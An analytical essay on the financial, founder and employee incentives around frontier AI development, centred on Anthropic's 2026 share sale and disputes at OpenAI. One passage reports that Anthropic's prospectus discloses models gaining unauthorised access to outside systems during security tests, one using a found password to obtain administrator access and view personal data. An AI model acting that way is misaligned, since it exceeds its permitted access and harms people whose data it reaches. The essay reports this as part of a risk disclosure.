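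The minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276 billion, are much firmer. Anthropic must pay them even if it uses less capacity, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. By comparison, customers had promised Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future business as of June, according to Kahn. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes the business as a "race between pay-per-token revenue growth and a contractually fixed compute bill" (a token is a small piece of text, the unit developers charge by).

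These contracts make caution more expensive. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months, customers would keep paying for the old one, but Anthropic would lose some of its expected revenue growth. In an average three months, about $17 billion of its commitments fall due. Anthropic could use any spare chips for safety tests at little extra cost, but it has recently been short of chips.

### What the prospectus told investors

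*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The prospectus warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies have given. It also discloses that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access and looked at someone's personal information.

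Anthropic also acknowledged that it may delay, restrict or decide not to release a model for safety reasons, and that any of these could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

It's hard to tell from a filing like this how worried the company is. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company knew about and left out, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can. The State of AI, a website, argues that the warnings still deserve more weight than the company's earlier talk about extinction, which had few downsides for it and helped its brand, because a company is legally answerable for what it tells investors. Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought it played the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business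 problem.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else, and he wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors because securities law requires a company to disclose what could reduce the value of an investment. Harm to other people therefore matters in a prospectus mainly when it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

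Investors had the chance to read the warnings and still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic shares. Some presumably think the danger is small, but even someone who thinks it is large may see no reason to avoid the shares. If AI kills everyone, people who refused to buy will die too, and their other investments will be worthless. One small investor's refusal would also barely change the odds of that happening. The share price is therefore very weak evidence of how likely investors think extinction is.

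### When owners can lose only their shares

Some AI disasters would leave many survivors who could claim compensation. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company would have to pay for uninsured damage itself until it ran out of money. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they could lose the value of their shares but not their other assets.

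Take an invented company worth $1 trillion that is deciding whether to release a model. The release has a 99% chance of earning $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which would bankrupt the company. The owners' expected gain, in billions of dollars, is

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8

For society as a whole, counting all of the damage, it is

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −80.2

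The owners correctly expect to gain $9.8 billion from a release that costs society $80.2 billion on average. Their calculation leaves out most of the harm, because the company could never pay for $9 trillion of the damage. The $90 billion difference between the owners' result and society's is 1% of that amount.

More generally, if a release would earn G and the company is worth W, its owners expect to gain as long as the chance of disaster is below G/(G + W). For the same $20 billion gain, this limit depends heavily on the company's value.

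| Value of the company | Chance of disaster below which the owners expect to gain |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2% |
| $200 billion | 9% |
| $50 billion | 29% |

Society as a whole expects to lose once the chance is above 0.2%. Even the trillion-dollar company would accept a risk nearly ten times that threshold, though it would be far more careful than the $50 billion one. A high share price gives owners more to lose, so investors who bid it up may encourage a little caution as well as growth.

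The example leaves out what customers gain. If the successful release were also worth at least $81 billion to other people, society would have a net gain too. That is possible for a widely used AI system, so the example doesn't show that real releases do more harm than good.

Unlike these owners, someone who has only lent the company money should prefer to wait, because a lender gets the same interest whether or not the release earns $20 billion but may not be repaid after a disaster. Many people who own a small piece of every large company through an index fund should also prefer to wait. If a third of the $9 trillion in unpaid damage falls on other companies in the fund, the release changes from an expected gain of $9.8 billion to an expected loss of $20.2 billion for these investors taken together.

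### Do investors always want speed?

A common view is that investors push developers to move faster, and that listing on a stock exchange adds to the pressure. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if Anthropic made safety decisions that hurt profits, its share price would react and investors would have reason to press the company. Those investors couldn't do much by voting, since the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. But a lower share price makes raising capital more expensive and reduces the wealth of the founders and of employees who hold an estimated $232 billion of shares.

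RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "the pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible". On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure. The prospectus is less definite, and Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will carry out most of its proposals for slowing down only if the rest of the industry does the same.

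OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a share sale in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he thought this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything going on with safety. He added that the company felt no pressure to do so. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he had safety and alignment work to do and arrangements to make with governments, and was happy to do this as a private company.

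Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, and the delay meant many of them would wait longer to cash in. They either accepted that or couldn't prevent it, which is some evidence that investors don't always get their money by the fastest route. It's much weaker evidence of caution about AI, because a company can postpone a share sale and keep training models at full speed. Altman's stated reason may not have been the only one, since OpenAI's losses might also have given it reason to wait. Garfinkle wondered whether fears about the future were easier to discuss than problems in the present.

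Staying private also has a drawback for safety, because a private company has to disclose much less. Anthropic had to disclose its finances and its models' break-ins before it could sell shares, while OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public only because somebody leaked them. Shareholders can also sue a listed company if it misleads them about a serious incident. This gives managers a reason to find problems early, though it may also tempt them to look less hard for problems they would have to report.

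Even investors who ignore the risk of extinction have reason to fear a smaller disaster. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, found that its clients worried about a large cyberattack by an AI model and about the government stepping in to regulate or stop development. An accident at a rival developer could also hurt investors. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Investors in one developer therefore have good reason to want the others to be careful. But they have less reason than they should to want care from their own developer, because competitors bear part of the harm from its accidents.

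Business customers reward some kinds of safety directly. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that leaks its records or deletes its files, and Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win such customers. A developer can lose a contract over such mistakes, so it will probably spend money to prevent them. But customers can't easily tell whether a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, and as with the client who hired the AI lawyer, most of the harm would fall on other people. Demand for reliability therefore funds safety research that also improves the product, but much less safety research of other kinds.

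Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the best evidence that investors will accept a company losing money on principle. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using them, and the Department of War declared the company a national security risk. Three months later, private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic. But the refusal limited who could use the models and for what, and did not slow their development. No one yet knows how shareholders would respond if Anthropic held back its best model for a year while a competitor released one.

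### If investors lost confidence

Anthropic listed on a day when US share indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors were growing nervous about the sums going into AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Customers also had doubts. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and found that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By late November, Anthropic's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). The real fall was probably smaller, because the first figure seems to include shares that employees and others could still claim. The shares already in existence were worth nearer $1.3 trillion at the first day's close.

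A lasting loss of confidence would slow the building of data centres before it stopped any developer from operating. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The owners of those sites rely on Anthropic's promise to pay rent when they raise money. If lenders doubted that promise, they would charge more or refuse to lend, and some of the sites would never open. Some of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments depends on this sort of financing.

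If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, Google can defer some of the money it has promised, when Anthropic would need it most. Failing to meet one obligation could also put Anthropic in default on others, and it might then have to repay debts early or lose access to computing capacity.

Slower construction would give safety researchers and governments more time. But developers under financial strain might cut safety work that brings in no revenue, or release models sooner to raise cash. Their owners would also have less to lose if the company's value fell. In the limited-liability example, a fall from $1 trillion to $200 billion would raise the risk owners would accept for the same $20 billion from 2% to 9%.

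A crash would also hit some developers harder than others. Google can pay for AI research from the profits of its other businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on outside money. Existing data centres would remain, probably at lower rents, so whoever could afford them would have plenty of compute.

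## Founders' beliefs and the argument that careful people should build it

Several founders of AI companies worried about AI years before it could make them rich, so money can't be the only reason they build it. They have stated some of their other reasons themselves, and critics and colleagues have inferred the rest from what the founders do.

### What the founders say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that no doctor could have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says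 AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The founders' letter that Anthropic published for its share sale also mentions cures, along with faster science and economic growth.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has long described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. Both aims reflect a good deal of curiosity. A founder can benefit from a cure that someone else's AI finds, but one who wants to make the discovery has to take part in building the AI.

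Some founders also say they are motivated by fear of who else might build advanced AI. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Amodei fears authoritarian governments, which he thinks would end up with the technology if companies in democracies refused to build it.

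### What others infer

Founders rarely say that they want power, but they have suspected one another of wanting it. In September 2017, while OpenAI's leaders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of the organisation, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and his fellow founder Greg Brockman. He reminded Musk that they all feared Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. He also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

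A special share gives Anthropic's founders half the votes but carries no right to the company's profits. The share is weak evidence of their motives, because founders would want the same votes whether they were seeking power, as critics of such arrangements believe, or only protecting the company's mission from impatient shareholders.

A wish for a place in history is even harder to detect. A founder who wants to cure cancer and one who wants to be remembered for curing it will do mostly the same things. They should act differently when a careful rival gets closer to the goal, because only the first would be glad to help. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI is still competing, though it could say that no rival has met the conditions.

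### The argument for taking part

Many founders accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still think they should build it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever they do.
2. A careful developer at the front of the field can make it safer.
3. This gain in safety is larger than the harm of speeding up the field.

Amodei thinks the chance that AI causes a disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see its internal workings, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Carefully built AI could also help defend against AI that other people build carelessly. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

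The third premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose safety researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples. A developer that brings superintelligence forward by two years prevents work that would have removed 19% of the risk, so it has to remove that much in some other way to break even. Hurrying does more harm when safety research is progressing faster. If researchers remove 30% a year, the developer has to make up for 51%.

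This creates a difficulty for Amodei, who now believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He says the models of 2023 were so limited that using them to study dangerous AI would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. If he is right, the world may have lost little useful safety research because of Anthropic's early work. But by the same reasoning, speeding up today would sacrifice much more of it, and he has proposed "pacing", or limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

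### The race to the top

Amodei supports the second premise with what he calls the "race to the top", which means showing that careful practices are possible and then using competition to spread them. He does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them, and its risk analyses so that the public can oversee the industry better. Good practices also attract talented staff, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices.

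Amodei gives an example of how this works in hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

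The mechanism is plausible, given how much developers will pay for a top researcher. But it should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily. A company might publish a safety report to win over ten good engineers, and still refuse to delay its best model for a year. Amodei is also describing his rivals from the outside, and they may become interested in a practice without adopting it.

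The public record gives this argument some support. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea within a year. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, a White House accord on superintelligence called for similar steps across the industry. But competition did not stop Anthropic from later dropping its policy's hardest promise, which was to pause on its own under certain conditions.

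Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. He writes that the leading company can influence others more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This is more moderate than Anthropic's comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

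### How the argument fared at OpenAI and Anthropic

Founders have now tried this argument at least twice. Before Altman and Musk started OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Before Amodei joined OpenAI, they also advised him against his push to build ever larger AI systems, which led to today's language models. They recall this in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of their book's online supplement.

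OpenAI hired people who took the danger seriously. In 2017 Amodei was working mainly on safety there, and he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate as more of them joined the field. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes years of conflict between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, which Brockman usually won.

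Amodei and six colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. If Anthropic's founders were right about OpenAI, having worried founders and a safety team is not enough to keep a developer careful.

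Founders who argued from the first premise, that AI was coming anyway, helped to make it true. People founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, and Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each new company made it more likely that someone else would carry on if any one developer stopped. The premise is much easier to believe now than it was in 2015, because there are several well-funded developers in at least two countries.

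Anthropic's history is a test of whether a careful company stays careful once it is winning. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic wasn't sure whether it should do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. By 2026 it thought it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with less and less human work. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus presents this push as the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the push fails.

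Each step may have been sensible on its own. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that reason can make almost any compromise look justified. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

Anthropic has also made sacrifices. Zarkesh credits it with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying the start of its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But Zarkesh doubts that its overall effect has been good, because it pushed the frontier forward and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Chinese developers also benefited by training their own models on the output of Anthropic's, a technique called distillation.

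Zarkesh also noticed an incentive to think badly of other people. Anthropic justifies staying ahead largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. This justification weakens as its opinion of Altman or the Chinese government improves, so its staff have a reason to think badly of both. That distrust can hinder an agreement to slow down. In November, for example, OpenAI published a closely guarded measure of how well its models predict text, which could help companies agree on a common pace. Zarkesh saw this as a sincere offer to cooperate, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have expected a pace based on that measure to work in its favor.

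Nobody can observe how the past five years would have gone without Anthropic, and one former employee's judgement can't settle it. Most of the evidence for the race to the top is about practices that spread, which bears on the second premise. Assessing the third premise requires a comparison with the time lost, which neither Amodei nor his critics have measured.

### The split with the safety community

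Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew.

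Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. This could be true even if Anthropic were the most careful developer. Suppose it has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while a less careful rival has a 20% chance of being first and a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic is then more likely to cause a catastrophe, at 6% against the rival's 5%. But if Anthropic dropped out and the rival took over its 60% chance of being first, the total risk from the two would rise from 11% to 20%, unless development slowed and the extra time made everyone safer.

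An Anthropic spokesperson replied to the critics in general terms, saying that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to its vision of systems that put safety and humans at the centre.

Yoshua Bengio objects to the argument that careful people should help build advanced AI. He writes that each American company believes it must reach recursive self-improvement before the others and claims that it alone would use it morally. At most one of them can be right. Bengio thinks that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and that being more careful than the rest is therefore not enough. He also told the UN Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions and then say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

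In his November essay, Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Bengio rejects the argument about authoritarian states and denies that any company is ready to build AI safely. Amodei promises to stop if he changes his mind, but the promise would be more credible if outsiders knew what would change it. That is harder to tell now that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

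In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. He also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that an industry can't police itself. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because governments require it, whereas outside evaluators with a desk at Anthropic might apply for jobs there. Amodei did ask governments to make such evaluators compulsory, and in November he outlined a law that would go further. This partly addresses Karpf's complaint about self-regulation, but not his suspicion that the rules would favour Anthropic.

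Amodei gave a fuller reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety laws, who had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. They included huge compute deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weakened safety policy and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called the compute and research spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the bill and two public statements better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

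He then offered his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocked many biology questions, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese companies and put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The two lists don't really contradict each other, since a company can give up a lot of revenue for safety and still speed up the field.

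The day before Anthropic's listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while racing to build what it warns about. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed. The signatories include both Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. A few, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run their own AI companies.

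Soares admits he isn't sure what a person should do if they could build a deadly technology more safely than the competition. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his username, So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater one to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. By that standard, a founder who believes the race leaves him no choice but to build should be trying harder than anyone to end it.

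### Are the warnings marketing?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw his remarks as a blunder or as calculated "fear marketing" weeks before the share sale.

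Alexander distinguishes several versions of the charge. Companies might be advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of office work. They might want to distract people from smaller, current harms. Or they might want regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor them and shut out smaller competitors.

He replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting extinction, but the result shows that the worry didn't come from company publicity. Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in technology.

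Company leaders also appear to tone down their fears in public. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and sound more afraid in private. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns, but not the threat to humanity's existence that he had described in 2015. In September, a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

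Alexander goes too far in calling all the marketing stories "clearly false". Early statements show that a founder's concern is real, but a sincere person can still choose a profitable moment to voice it. The regulatory capture story is the hardest to dismiss. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency at that same 2023 hearing, and Karpf points out that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs. Someone who truly fears AI may still prefer the rules that hurt his competitors most. That possibility justifies examining the rules closely, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger exists.

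Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a profitable warning can be true and an unprofitable one false. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of warning of extinction whether or not the danger is real, because the warning is good for business either way. Hearing it should then leave your estimate of the danger unchanged. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if he were less likely to give it when the danger was real than when it wasn't.

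Reassurance from people with a stake in AI needs the same treatment. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, so he gains when worried researchers leave the big companies. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risk very small. Anthropic needs this belief to be true more than any other, and its founders would have a strong incentive to hold it even if it were false.

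## Employees, contractors, evaluators and other helpers

A founder who believes that careful people should build advanced AI still needs thousands of others to do most of the work. These helpers rarely decide whether a project goes ahead, but they can refuse to take part or warn others about what they have seen. They may lose something by doing either.

### What employees stand to lose

Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each by NPR's figures. The estimate seems to leave out the founders. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that other current and former staff, along with directors and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. NPR says employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings. If the same limit applied to this whole group, they own about 3.15 billion shares, worth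 $261 billion at the offer price. Individual holdings also differ widely, since someone who joined in 2021 probably has far more than someone who joined this summer.

Companies usually hand over shares gradually, a process called vesting. Under a typical four-year schedule, an employee with a $4 million grant receives a quarter of the shares each year. If she resigns after two years, she gives up half of them, which would be worth $4 million if the share price had doubled by then. Unvested shares therefore give her a reason to stay, which grows stronger as the share price rises. She keeps her vested shares whether or not she stays, and gains if their price rises.

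Insiders also have to wait to sell most of their shares, under a lock-up agreement meant to stop them from selling too many at once straight after a listing. Under Anthropic's agreement, up to 303 million more shares become free to sell on each of December 15 and January 5, then 353 million on each of January 19 and February 2. About 1.7 billion more follow after the annual results. These later batches probably include investors' shares as well.

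Suppose a researcher with $40 million in shares finds a safety problem this month. Fixing it would delay a model by three months, and she expects the news to lower the share price by 10%. Reporting the problem could cost her $4 million, about what Anthropic spends on an average employee in three years. She would lose nothing if the price recovered before she sold. Reporting the same problem in two years would also cost her much less, because she may have sold most of her shares by then.

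This incentive may be weaker than it appears from the numbers. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell to $88.30 within days, so employees have already seen bigger swings that had nothing to do with a safety delay. Someone left with $36 million is still rich, and an employee who has sold a tenth of an average holding has over $4 million in cash. That makes it easier to annoy the boss or resign. A new employee with a mortgage and no vested shares may have more to fear. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

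Keeping shares is risky too. Shares in the chip company Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. A cautious employee has good reason to sell some shares as soon as possible, whatever she thinks about AI safety, so large sales by staff are poor evidence that they have lost faith in the company.

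Career prospects and visa rules also discourage employees from leaving. The leading developers have the most chips and the strongest unreleased models, so someone who wants to study those models usually has to work there. Foreign employees on common US work visas generally have 60 days to find another sponsor after a job ends. Safety researchers can move to organizations such as METR or Bengio's LawZero. But for an engineer who trains large models, the best-paid alternative is at a rival developer, and moving there may not slow AI development at all.

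### Agreements not to talk

Employees of AI companies, like those at most technology companies, sign confidentiality agreements. These protect trade secrets, and some secrecy is good for safety because criminals could use a leaked model or security flaw. Non-disparagement agreements go further: they forbid even criticism that reveals no secrets.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had promised. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the equity provision. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity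 and released most former staff from the agreement.

Anthropic used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, one of its founders said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

Under OpenAI's old terms, former employees could lose a great deal of money for speaking out. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent out of contentment or because of a signed agreement. OpenAI removed that financial risk for people who had left when it dropped the terms, but ordinary confidentiality rules remain. Employees who want to warn the public about a danger still have to work out how much they can say, and the company is usually the first to judge whether they have said too much.

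### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic in September, and warned that the company was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit his job. According to the news site Digital Market Reports, he called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

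Neither company stopped work, and both can hire replacements. A resignation has more effect through what other people learn from it. Coxon's is more informative than most because he lost money by resigning, so his shares can't explain his warning, though his estimate of the danger could still be wrong. Robinson's complaint is useful because the person who writes a company's safety reports is well placed to know what goes into them.

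Employees have much more power when they act together. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back as chief executive, and the board did so. The staff used that power to keep the company together. No comparable group has yet threatened to leave over the release of a dangerous model.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the end of September 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

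OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. In a public statement reported by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not publicly specified the violations.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied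 leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI could have issued the same statement whether it was protecting real secrets or getting rid of awkward employees. Both accounts may also be partly true, because a manager can enforce a real rule more strictly against an awkward employee than against others. An independent person who saw the alleged violations and knew how OpenAI had treated similar ones could say much more.

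The three dismissed employees wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals was making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors can see. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired have reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules about what employees may share.

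### People who write the tasks and grade the answers

After a model is first trained on text, much of its further training depends on contractors. They write questions with good answers for the model to imitate, or choose the better of two answers it has given. For harder work, experts design a realistic task and list the points that a correct result must include. The developer can then have the model attempt the task many times and reinforce the attempts that score well. Developers buy much of this work from data companies such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit the contractors and check their output.

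Pay depends heavily on how rare the contractor's knowledge is. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. In October 2025 Mercor said its average pay was above $85 an hour, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models to do financial work. Work that doesn't need specialist knowledge pays far less. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project that paid about 5,000 contractors $21 an hour, and offered many of them similar work at $16.

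These contractors may be training a system to replace them. The obvious reason is that they need the money, but the work can also make sense for someone who is financially comfortable and expects to lose by automation. Suppose an accountant who earns $80,000 a year is offered $20,000 for a few weeks of writing tasks, and 10,000 such contractors would together bring the automation of accounting forward by one year. Her share is one ten-thousandth of a year, or $8 in lost salary, so she gains $19,992 by accepting.

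If there are 1.5 million accountants in the country, her work costs the whole profession $12 million. Much of that money goes to clients, who pay less for accounting, so it isn't all a loss to society. But each accountant gains by accepting the work, even though accountants as a group would be better off refusing it.

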